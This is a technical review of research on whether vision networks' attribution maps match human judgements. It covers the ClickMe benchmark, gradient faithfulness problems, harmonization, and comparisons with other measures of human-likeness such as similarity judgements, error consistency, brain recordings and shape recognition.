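
On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the maps and the AUC. Masked had the highest AUC, but its maps were slightly worse than those from ordinary training. On pneumonia, ActDiff generalised best although its maps got worse. GradMask had the best maps but did no better than guessing. Maps made by covering parts of the image showed a similar mismatch between map quality and performance, so gradients are not the only reason for it.

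Better maps accompanied better generalisation on an artificial task, where the misleading cue was a small box in a corner. In X-rays, the cue may instead be spread across the whole image, including the relevant region. For example, a difference in contrast between two hospitals' machines would affect the heart as much as the shoulders. A network could then rely on the relevant region and still use the misleading cue.

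Viviano and colleagues caution that they used small samples and large differences between training and test data, so the link may be stronger elsewhere. A similar test for harmonized networks would use photographs of objects outside their usual surroundings, such as otters on land. If harmonization makes a network rely more on the object, its accuracy should fall less on these photographs than the accuracy of an ordinary network otherwise trained the same way.

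## Whether an attribution map reflects what a network computes

A network's human feature alignment depends on which parts of an image the network uses, how well the attribution method finds them, and how well the human map records what people use. Any of these can cause a low score. A high score is also ambiguous, because a method that tends to highlight objects will agree with people whatever the network does. Fel gives the example of a network that recognises a cat by the grass around it. A map that correctly highlights the grass would score badly against human judgements, even though someone checking the network needs that map.

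### Methods define importance differently

Fel writes that the central question in attribution is what "importance" means. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a pixel. Occlusion covers one part of the image and measures how much the output drops. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what a part adds to the output over every combination of the other parts.

These definitions can disagree even when nothing goes wrong in the calculation. The hare example used earlier for masking shows how, with one network that needs to see either the ears or the eyes and another that needs both. If $e$ and $y$ measure how visible the ears and eyes are, from 0 to 1, their outputs could be $\min(1,\,e+y)$ and $e\times y$. When both parts are fully visible, the methods give the ears and eyes these values:

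| Method | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The gradient and occlusion maps miss both the ears and the eyes in the first network, because removing either one has no effect as long as the other remains. If the grass has even a slight influence on the output, it will rank above the hare. The Shapley value gives credit to both parts but does not distinguish between the two networks.

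Most photographs of objects probably contain several parts that would each be enough to identify the object. A network that recognises objects very reliably could get a low score on attribution maps computed from gradients, because the photograph contains more evidence than the network needs.

### The same answers with a different map

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, found a more basic problem with gradients. A network first computes a raw output for each category, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $f_1,\dots,f_C$ into probabilities:

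$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Adding the same function of the image, $g(x)$, to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels out. The network's probabilities and answers therefore stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i+\nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any function with a gradient, the resulting attribution map can be almost anything.

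Suppose an image has just two pixels, with brightness $a$ for an ear and $b$ for the grass, and a network has to choose between "hare" and "dog". Its logits are $3a$ and $a$, so only the ear matters. We then add $g=10b-3a$ to both. With $a=1$, the two networks compare as follows, with gradients listed as ear, then grass:

| | Original network | With $g$ added |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "hare" | $3a$ | $10b$ |
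| Logit for "dog" | $a$ | $10b-2a$ |
| Probability of "hare" | 88% | 88% |
| Gradient of the "hare" logit | 3, 0 | 0, 10 |
| Gradient of the log-probability of "hare" | 0.24, 0 | 0.24, 0 |
| Gradient of the "hare" logit minus the average logit | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The second network's logit map assigns all the importance to the grass, which has no effect on the network's answers. If people mark the ear, the first network's map matches their markings perfectly and the second's does not match them at all, even though no test of the networks' answers could distinguish the two.

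A network's answers can also change while its logit gradients stay the same. Adding a large constant to the "dog" logit alone makes the network answer "dog" to every image, but it doesn't change any logit's gradient, because the gradient of a constant is zero.

A theorem in Fel's thesis states that if two networks' gradients for an output are the same for every possible image, the outputs differ by at most a constant. Fel infers that learning a model's explanations implicitly means learning its decisions. But with several categories, each logit can differ by its own constant, which can change the category the network chooses. The theorem also requires the full gradient at every possible image, whereas the alignment score uses only the order of the values on a limited set of photographs.

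### Which gradients avoid the problem

The last two rows of the table are the same for both networks. The gradient of the log-probability is

$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$$

so anything added to all the logits drops out. The same is true of the gradient of the probability, of the usual classification loss, and of any difference between logits. For a given image, the first two are just multiples of the log-probability gradient. They rank the pixels identically once we ignore the sign, so it makes no difference to human feature alignment which of them a benchmark uses. What matters is whether it takes the gradient before or after the softmax.

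The ClickMe benchmark probably takes the gradient before the softmax. Fel and colleagues define the map as $\nabla_x f(x)$, the gradient of the network's output, which could mean the output before or after the softmax. In his thesis, Fel notes that $f$ in this formula often represents the logit for a specific category. Anyone who scores a network with the project page's notebooks could compute both versions and see whether the result changes.

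Lerma and Lucas, in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, see advantages in taking the gradient either before or after the softmax. A drawback of taking it after is that the gradient of the log-probability almost vanishes when a network is very confident, and Srinivas and Fleuret point out that noise can then easily dominate it. Subtracting the average logit, as in the last row of the table, removes the shared function without making the gradient vanish as confidence rises.

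Srinivas and Fleuret also show that gradients taken after the softmax can change greatly when the network hardly changes. Their example adds a small, rapidly varying wave, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the probability of the right answer changes by at most about 0.1%, but the gradient at a pixel can change by as much as 10. The new gradient correctly describes the effect of tiny changes to the image, but it is misleading about any change large enough for a person to notice, which is the kind that matters to someone reading the map.

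### Why ordinary gradients look sensible

If logit gradients could be anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks tend to highlight objects. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier's logits also form a model of what images of each category look like. If we treat $e^{f_i(x)}$ as proportional to the probability of image $x$ among images of category $i$, then

$$\nabla f_i(x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)$$

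On this reading, the gradient shows which changes would make the picture more typical of its category, whether or not they help distinguish that category from others. Fur is typical of hares, but dogs have it too. A map could highlight the fur and match a person's marking of the whole animal, even if the network distinguished hares from dogs by their ears alone.

To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. One version had an extra loss called score-matching, which makes the implicit model fit real images better. Another had a loss that makes it fit worse, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. The researchers then generated images by following each network's gradients from a random start, and checked how often a separately trained network recognised the intended category:

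| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With score-matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With the opposite loss | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The gradient maps followed the same pattern. They looked clearest for the networks with score-matching or the gradient penalty, and noisiest for the network with the opposite loss. The score-matched network had better maps than the ordinary one, though it was almost six points less accurate. On a plot of accuracy against human feature alignment, such a pair could look like evidence that accuracy makes networks less human-like, even if the extra loss caused the difference.

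The penalty on large gradients worked at least as well as score-matching, although it does not explicitly train a model of images. Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that adversarial training has a similar effect. If so, this is another reason robust networks score well against ClickMe maps, because their gradients may better show what a typical object looks like.

The most recent ClickMe experiment bears on this idea because its networks use the same interpretation of logits. In the networks of Chang Ortega and colleagues, each logit splits into two terms:

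$$f_i(x)=\log p_i(x)+\log\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$$

The second term is the same for every category, so it does not affect which category the network chooses. Discriminative training depends only on the first term, and generative training shapes the second. When the generative weight is zero, the training objective does not constrain the second term, so that term's gradient could be diffuse for reasons unrelated to how the network classifies objects.

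Their appendix describes the attribution map as coming from the "energy density" that the network has learned. If this means the second term alone, the maps show what the network treats as a likely image, not what determines its answer. But purely generative training did not give the highest score, so a better model of images cannot be the whole explanation. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that people mark features that separate categories, which a network needs discriminative training to learn, but acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

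### Checking maps by removing pixels

A common test of faithfulness removes pixels in the order given by the map and measures how the network's output changes. If the map is right, removing the pixels ranked most important should lower the output quickly, and removing those ranked least important should barely change it.

The result depends on how researchers carry out the test. The change in a logit includes any change in the function shared by all categories, so Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy instead. Removing pixels also creates images unlike those the network learned from. Fel describes a method, ROAR, that deals with this by retraining the network after each removal, but we then learn about the retrained networks and only indirectly about the original. He also reports a criticism that the test favours attribution methods that replace missing pixels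 the same way the test does.

Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that a map marked as least important with the image's average pixel value, then measured accuracy. They first tested each network with its own maps. The networks trained with score-matching or the gradient penalty did best, but this may be because they cope better with altered images. So the researchers then used the maps from each of the four networks to choose which pixels to replace for the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks were better guides to the ordinary network's behaviour than its own gradients.

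This is good evidence that a network's gradient can poorly reflect which parts of an image the network depends on. It suggests that some low alignment scores come from the map rather than the network. But the test may also favour any map that concentrates on the object, since covering the background often has little effect on the network's output. Srinivas and Fleuret also used only small images and a single network design.

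The same procedure could help interpret ClickMe scores. Researchers could remove either the pixels that people ranked lowest or those that the network's own gradient ranked lowest, and compare how much accuracy falls in each case. If it fell less with the human ranking, the network would depend more on the parts people marked than its alignment score suggests.

### Maps of untrained and altered networks

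Another way to check an attribution method is to apply it to a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about objects, so its map should differ from a trained network's. Fel recounts that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some methods gave similar maps for trained and randomised networks. He compares these maps to contour detection, since they pick out edges in the picture regardless of what the network has learned.

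This test is useful for ruling out bad methods, but passing it doesn't show that a method is faithful, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong about both networks. A map that stays similar isn't always a sign of failure either. An untrained convolutional network also responds to edges, and a picture with one bright object on a plain background gives any network little else to respond to.

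As a related control, Chang Ortega and colleagues scored the network that compresses their images without the training they add to it. It scored lower than the networks with mixed training, which shows that compression alone did not produce the peak score. A survey of ordinary networks could similarly include untrained copies. If an untrained copy of DenseNet121 scored 20%, for example, the trained network's 38% would be much less impressive.

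Researchers have also changed maps on purpose. Srinivas and Fleuret cite *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019), which showed that altering a network can change its maps without affecting its performance. They also cite several papers, including *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), that show that slightly altering an image can produce a very different map. These studies show that maps can mislead, but they don't show that the maps in the ClickMe surveys do, because nobody tampered with the networks or photographs in those surveys.

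Harmonization is closer to the first case, because it trains a network's maps. If those maps are logit gradients, the network could in principle learn a function that highlights the parts people mark and add it to every logit. This would satisfy the part of the loss that compares maps without changing any of the network's answers. The network's layers would still have to detect those parts, so its internal activity might also predict brain recordings better.

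A function shared by all the logits could not explain why the harmonized transformer's answers on partly hidden images became more like people's, so that result is the best evidence that harmonization does more than change the maps. Rescoring harmonized networks with the average logit subtracted would show how much of the improvement in their scores comes from the shared function.

### Can people learn from the maps what a network does?

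If attribution maps show what a network relies on, people who study a few of them should get better at predicting the network's answers. Fel's thesis reports an experiment that tested this with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, they saw five images with the network's answers, with or without attribution maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. A control group saw maps of the parts of an image that stand out visually, which contain no information about the network.

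There were three tasks. In the first, a network told huskies from wolves but relied on the background. In the second, a network separated two families of leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified. The table shows people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of those who saw no maps, so a value above 1 means the maps helped:

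| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Attribution maps helped people notice that the network used the background, and Grad-CAM helped most, so the maps in that task must contain information about the network. On ImageNet, where the ClickMe score also applies, none of the methods helped.

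The maps may have been correct despite the failure on ImageNet. Fel favours the explanation that a map shows where the network finds its evidence but not what it detects there. If two categories have similar ears, knowing that the ears matter helps little without knowing which ear shape the network associates with each category. Across methods and tasks, the maps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked more alike.

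Maps that did well in pixel-removal tests were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. Removal tests and prediction tests favour different methods, though both seem like reasonable ways to judge a map. This makes it hard to choose an attribution method for the ClickMe score based on faithfulness.

### Would another method rank the networks differently?

Applying the same procedure to every network does not guarantee that the gradient maps will be equally inaccurate. This weakens the best defence of the ClickMe surveys, which is that they compare networks with one another, so equally inaccurate maps would make every score too low but still rank the networks correctly.

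We can work out how much variation in error a ranking could tolerate. By the earlier noise calculation, a network that would score $t$ with clean maps scores about $t\sqrt{s}$ if the meaningful pattern makes up a share $s$ of their variance. A network A with a higher clean score than network B stays ahead only if

$$\frac{t_A}{t_B}>\sqrt{\frac{s_B}{s_A}}$$

If A would score 38% and B 33% with clean maps, their measured scores are equal when the pattern makes up 45% of the variance in A's maps and 60% in B's. Differences this large in the pattern's share are plausible, because the surveys include networks with and without pooling, with transformer layers, and with adversarial training. Larger gaps between measured scores are more reliable, but only if the error is random. It might not be, since a function shared by all the logits could shift one network's map towards the object and another's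 towards the background.

The claim about accuracy also requires that error in the attribution maps be unrelated to a network's accuracy. This could fail if more accurate networks produce noisier maps or have more surplus evidence.

The existing checks cover only some of these possibilities. Fel and colleagues lowered the resolution of the maps, but this cannot remove a misleading pattern that covers a large area. Their comparison with attention rollout involved only two networks. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, switching the attribution method changed the order of the six networks below first place.

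A stronger test would use a method that works differently. Fel, who has inspected thousands of maps, reports that attribution methods fall into clusters that tend to give similar explanations. Gradients and SmoothGrad are in one cluster, methods that cover parts of the image are in another, and Grad-CAM and its variants are in a third. Agreement between gradients and SmoothGrad would therefore be weak evidence that a ranking is robust.

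The clusters also differ in how smooth their maps are. Maps made by covering parts of the image contain mostly broad patterns, whereas gradient maps also contain much fine detail. Human maps are also quite smooth, so covering methods may give every network a higher score. Researchers should therefore compare how the networks rank under each method rather than their scores.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the 84 networks in the 2022 survey or the larger set in 2025. Computing time is no longer a good reason to avoid it. Covering each cell of a 14-by-14 grid in turn takes 196 runs of the network per image, or about 16 million runs for 84 networks and 1,000 images. At 1,000 runs a second, that would take under five hours, though the largest networks would be slower. RISE, which covers many random patches at once, needs about 8,000 runs per image and would take roughly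 eight days at that speed.

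## Whether different measures of alignment agree

Even a perfectly faithful attribution map shows only which parts of an image a network relies on. Two networks that both depend on a hare's ears could have the same map, even if one encodes the ears' outline and the other the texture of their fur. Other comparisons between networks and people can detect this difference, but the published evidence suggests that they rank networks in a different order than human feature alignment does. The map score therefore probably can't serve as a summary of how human-like a network is.

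### What the other measures record

Similarity judgements show which objects a network treats as alike. In the odd-one-out task, people see three photographs and pick the one that least belongs. Researchers predict a network's choice by finding the two photographs that produce the most similar activity inside the network and taking the third. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) uses the THINGS collection, which contains 4.7 million such choices among photographs of 1,854 objects. People who judge the same three photographs agree only about two-thirds of the time, compared with a third of the time if they guessed. The task can reveal that a network treats a hare as more like a fur coat than like a frog, which a map of the important features in the hare photograph could not show.

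Error consistency measures whether a network and a person tend to fail on the same images. Chang Ortega and colleagues use a benchmark of 85,120 answers from 90 people to altered images, such as blurred photographs, rotated pictures and silhouettes. Error consistency between people is about 0.39, so we should not expect a network to score much higher. An attribution map does not record whether the answer was right, and two networks could respond to the same region of a blurred photograph but name different objects.

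Brain recordings can be compared with a network's internal activity layer by layer. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) uses both main methods. Linear predictivity fits a weighted sum of a layer's activity to the activity in one part of the brain, then tests the prediction on new images. Representational similarity analysis needs no such fitting. It tabulates how much the layer's responses differ between images, does the same for the brain area, and compares the two tables. Either method can match early layers to V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and later layers to the inferotemporal cortex. An attribution map covers the whole calculation from pixels to answer, so it does not show what any one layer encodes.

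### Forty-two networks with every score

In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) collected existing scores to see whether the measures agree. Most came from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that compares networks with brain recordings and behaviour. They added scores for the odd-one-out task and for human feature alignment, which they call attention map similarity. For the 42 networks that had every score, they calculated the rank correlation between each pair of measures.

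Human feature alignment did not correlate significantly with any other measure. Odd-one-out scores correlated more closely with measures for V1 than with measures for the inferotemporal cortex or other behavioural measures. This is surprising, because V1 responds mainly to simple patterns such as edges, while people doing the odd-one-out task presumably think about what the objects are.

Ahlert and colleagues used a strict significance threshold because they tested many pairs. With 42 networks, a correlation had to reach about 0.49 to pass. A true correlation of 0.4 would do so only about a quarter of the time, and even the 0.51 that Fel and colleagues found between ClickMe and masking scores would barely have passed. The result is good evidence against close agreement between the map score and the other measures, but it does not rule out a moderate relationship.

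The measures already in Brain-Score do not agree much either. Across the 80 networks with all those scores, the average correlation between measures was 0.198. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if the measures are all sound, they capture different aspects of human-likeness. Noise could also explain some of the disagreement. If half of the variation in each of two measures were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.3.

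Low agreement between measures makes it hard to combine them into one score. Brain-Score averages each network's neural and behavioural scores, but the two are on different scales. The behavioural scores explain 95% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 33% for the neural scores. The two networks ranked highest overall came only 71st and 75th on the neural scores.

Ahlert and colleagues compared this average with two alternatives:

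| Way of combining the scores | Correlation with the original ranking | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give every measure the same mean and spread, then average | 0.92 | A network's score changes when someone adds other networks |
| Average the network's ranks | 0.47 | Ignores how large the differences are |

They describe the changes in ranking as arguably not dramatic, but a correlation of 0.47 means that many networks move a long way. They do not expect one method to suit every purpose. They advise treating alignment as having several dimensions, and deciding what conditions a combined score should satisfy before choosing how to calculate it. For example, a benchmark might discount a good match to the inferotemporal cortex if the network matches the earlier areas poorly. This is a reason to report the human feature alignment score beside the others instead of averaging it with them.

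### Changing only the training goal

Because the networks in such a survey differ in many ways at once, the controlled experiment by Chang Ortega and colleagues offers a clearer comparison of the measures. Each of their 11 networks learns by increasing

$$\alpha\,c\,\mathcal{L}_G+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the log-probability that the network gives to the right category, $\mathcal{L}_G$ is the log-probability that it gives to the image itself, and $\alpha$ is the weight on generative training. The factor $c$ rescales the generative term so that both terms change the network by similar amounts. Without it, one term could be far stronger than the other, and $\alpha = 0.5$ would not balance them evenly.

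The researchers compared the networks with people on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What people did | Best generative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Small distortions | Chose which of two distorted image patches looked closer to the original, or whether they saw a difference | About 0.6 |
| Gloss | Rated how shiny computer-generated surfaces looked | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Named small photographs, with about 51 people per image | 0.8 |
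| Errors | Named objects in altered images | 0.5–0.6 |
| Shape against texture | Named images with the outline of one object and the texture of another | 0.5–0.6 |
| ClickMe | Marked the important parts of a photograph | 0.3 |

The best weight was between the extremes on all six benchmarks, but this alone is weak evidence. If the scores were unrelated to the weight, the best of the 11 settings would fall between the extremes 9 times out of 11 on any one benchmark, and on all six about 30% of the time. A network with a weight of 1 also never learns from category labels, so it could hardly do well on the three benchmarks that involve naming objects. The shape of the curves is stronger evidence. On the error benchmark, for example, Chang Ortega and colleagues report that agreement with people improves steadily towards the middle.

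Shape bias, the share of answers that follow the outline when outline and texture conflict, instead kept rising with the generative weight, to nearly 0.7 compared with about 0.96 for people. The paper still places the best setting near the middle, apparently because it measures distance from people on accuracy as well as shape bias.

An earlier study found that a generative network predicted people's gloss ratings better than a discriminative one, but the two networks also had different designs. When the design was the same, purely discriminative training did better than purely generative training, and an even mix did better than both. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026), which found that blurring the input to an ordinary classifier reproduces part of the apparent advantage of generative networks.

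In this experiment, the measures also disagree about networks that differ in only one respect. For the same ImageNet networks, a weight of 0.3 gave the best ClickMe score, while weights of 0.5 to 0.6 gave the best scores on the distortion, error and shape tests. The network with the most human-like maps therefore did not make the most human-like errors. The gap is modest, and each setting was tested with only two training runs. The best weight for uncertainty, 0.8, is harder to compare because those networks learned from a different set of images.

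### How that study computed its ClickMe maps

To carry the gradient from the compressed code $z$ back to the pixels, Chang Ortega and colleagues multiplied the gradient of the network's log-density by the decoder's Jacobian $J$, a table of how much each pixel changes when each number in the code changes:

$$\phi=J\,\nabla_z\log p(z)$$

The resulting map shows how the picture would change if the code moved in the direction to which the network assigns a higher probability. An ordinary gradient instead shows how the output would change if a pixel changed. Suppose the code has two numbers, and raising the first by 1 brightens the ear by 1, while raising the second by 1 brightens the grass by 5. If the gradient is 2 for the first number and 1 for the second, the map's value is 2 for the ear and 5 for the grass. The ordinary gradient is also 2 for the ear but only 0.2 for the grass, because brightening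 the grass by 1 requires raising the second number by only 0.2.

The two methods can therefore rank the same regions in opposite orders. All 11 networks share one decoder, so it is still reasonable to compare them with one another. Their scores are not directly comparable with those in the 2022 survey, which used ordinary gradients.

### Turning similarity judgements into heatmaps

Similarity judgements do not show which parts of a picture people compared. Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024), in *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, estimate this with the network VGG16. They used human similarity judgements for 720 images in six groups of 120, such as animals, fruits and furniture, and the network's internal activity for the same images.

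The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 units, each with its own grid of activity across the image. Truong and colleagues switched off one unit at a time and checked whether the network's similarities still matched people's. The importance of unit $k$ is

$$\text{AIS}_k=\rho(Z,H)-\rho(Z^{(\neg k)},H)$$

where $H$ holds the human similarities, $Z$ the network's similarities, and $Z^{(\neg k)}$ the network's similarities without that unit. If the correlation falls from 0.600 to 0.599, the unit's score is 0.001, and few units averaged more than that. A negative score means that the network matches people better without the unit.

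To draw a heatmap for one image, the researchers switched off each unit for that image only and compared the image's similarities to the other 119 images. They set negative scores to zero and used the rest as weights to average the units' activity grids. The calculation resembles class activation mapping, but the weights come from human judgements, so the heatmap estimates which parts of the image matter to people.

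Truong and colleagues kept only the high-scoring units and used them to predict similarities they had held back. Predictions improved in all 12 tests, which covered six groups of images and two versions of VGG16 trained on different photographs. This supports the scores for units across a whole group of images, but it does not directly test the heatmaps for single images, because nobody covered the highlighted parts to see whether people's judgements changed.

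The heatmaps also depend on the network. The median correlation between heatmaps from the two versions of VGG16 was 0.80 for animals but only 0.56 for vegetables. In every group except animals, about a tenth of the images had correlations below 0.2.

Truong and colleagues then compared the top 5% of pixels in each heatmap with the top 5% in predictions of where people look. The most salient pixels were on average 12 to 13 times as likely as other pixels to be among the most important for comparison. At a ratio of 13, about 41% of the most salient pixels are also among the most important. The average ratio was around 30 for animals and 6 to 7 for vegetables.

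Some of the mismatches make sense. A banner of colourful peppers on a truck was salient, but the heatmap highlighted the area around the wheels, which helps to distinguish trucks from trains and motorcycles. One monkey's face was salient but not important for comparison, possibly because a face helps to identify a monkey but is less useful for telling it apart from other animals. ClickMe players almost always mark an animal's face, so a heatmap like this could disagree with a ClickMe map even though both are meant to show which features matter to people. Truong and colleagues did not compare their heatmaps with ClickMe maps, which would have shown how often the two disagree.

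### Flexible fitting can favour the wrong network

Researchers often adjust a network's activity before comparing it with human data. For odd-one-out judgements, they multiply the activity matrix $X$, which has one row per image, by a fitted matrix $W$. The similarities are then

$$S=(XW)(XW)^{\top}$$

For a layer with 2,048 units, $W$ contains about 4.2 million adjustable numbers. Avitan and Golan asked whether the network that predicts best after $W$ is fitted is also the one most like people.

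The researchers fitted 20 networks to the THINGS judgements. They then used one fitted network in place of the human participants to generate simulated choices, with as much random variation as real people show. They fitted all 20 networks to these choices from scratch, including the one that generated them. If the comparison works, that network should predict new choices best.

The network that produced the simulated judgements scored highest in fewer than 80% of simulations, even with 4.2 million judgements. With 100,000 judgements, still a large experiment, it scored highest less than half the time. Giving every network the same number of adjustable values did not help. The mistakes were also systematic, because a ResNet50 trained with CLIP often scored highest on data that other networks had produced. Networks whose similarities changed most during fitting were among the hardest to identify.

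Less flexible fitting made it easier to identify the right network but made the predictions less accurate. Avitan and Golan therefore recommend checking both identification and predictive accuracy, and testing networks on images for which they make different predictions. They studied only odd-one-out judgements, so the exact percentages do not carry over to other measures. Comparisons with real human data are also harder in one respect, because none of the candidate networks is the human visual system.

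Human feature alignment in its basic form has an advantage over these methods because it involves no fitting. Researchers introduce a little fitting when they choose the attention head or the amount of blur that best matches people, as in some of the gaze studies. Harmonization involves much more, since it adjusts the whole network to human maps. A harmonized vision transformer and a harmonized ConvNext Tiny, which is convolutional, both scored about 73%, so we cannot use their scores to determine which design is closer to human vision.

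### Different networks fit the brain equally well

Höfling and colleagues compared 47 networks with brain scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second videos. They treated a network as equivalent to the best one for a brain region if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval. Most regions had several such networks. The top group included CLIP networks, a network trained to reconstruct three-dimensional scenes, and V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels.

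With linear predictivity, the best networks predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. But noise in a single person's recording lowers the score another person's brain can reach, so matching that score does not make a network as human-like as another person. Höfling and colleagues note that comparing each person with the average of the others gives a substantially higher reference score.

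To distinguish between the equivalent networks, the researchers checked how each one relates to the other visual regions. One person's V1 activity closely resembles another person's V1 activity, but it resembles activity in some other regions much less. A network layer that works like V1 should show a similar pattern. A layer that matches V1 and all the later regions equally well is a poor model of V1, even though it may be a useful predictor.

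The profiles were consistent across people, and no network matched them as well as another person's brain did. V-JEPA 2, which had the highest overall scores, matched the profiles of most regions poorly. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) reports that, in some cases, a trained network and one with random weights predicted brain responses with about equal accuracy but captured different parts of the responses.

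Höfling and colleagues note that there are many ways to match the brain poorly and few ways to match it well. The same applies to matching human maps. Suppose two networks' maps of a photograph both correlate at 0.25 with the human map, which is DenseNet121's average. Their correlation with each other could be anywhere from about −0.88 to 1. If both correlated at 0.9 with the human map, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62. At the levels in the ClickMe surveys, two networks with equal scores may therefore produce maps that have almost nothing in common.

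### Recognising objects by their overall shape

A map of locations cannot show whether a network uses an object's overall shape, because that shape depends on how the parts fit together. A map could highlight a cat's whole outline even if the network only detected short pieces of fur along the edge.

In an *iScience* study, Kato, He and colleagues tested this ability in people and in more than 200 networks that varied in design and training. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some versions were plain black silhouettes, and others showed only a texture, such as fur. A third kind filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline.

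No network reproduced the human pattern across all the versions, and the networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. The variety of networks makes it unlikely that a single design or training method caused this. But most networks learn from photographs, so some of the gap may come from unfamiliar pictures. As with the broken outlines that Lonnqvist and colleagues used, the networks' internal activity may contain more information than their answers show.

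*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* compares people with five leading networks on images where shape and texture conflict. When only the outline showed the object's shape, people named the shape correctly 87% of the time, while the networks averaged 35%. People were told whether to judge shape or texture, but the networks were not, so the tests were not identical. The networks also named the texture correctly 27% of the time, but even if all of those answers had named the shape correctly instead, they would have reached only about 62%.

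A low shape score in such a test can mean that a network cannot use shape, or only that it gives more weight to texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removes this ambiguity with pairs of pictures made from the same patches, arranged to show different objects. A network must classify both pictures correctly, and random guessing among the nine categories would succeed less than 2% of the time. A network that only adds up evidence from separate patches would give both pictures the same answer, so it could never get a pair right. BagNet33, the ordinary network closest to people in the 2022 masking test, works in roughly this way.
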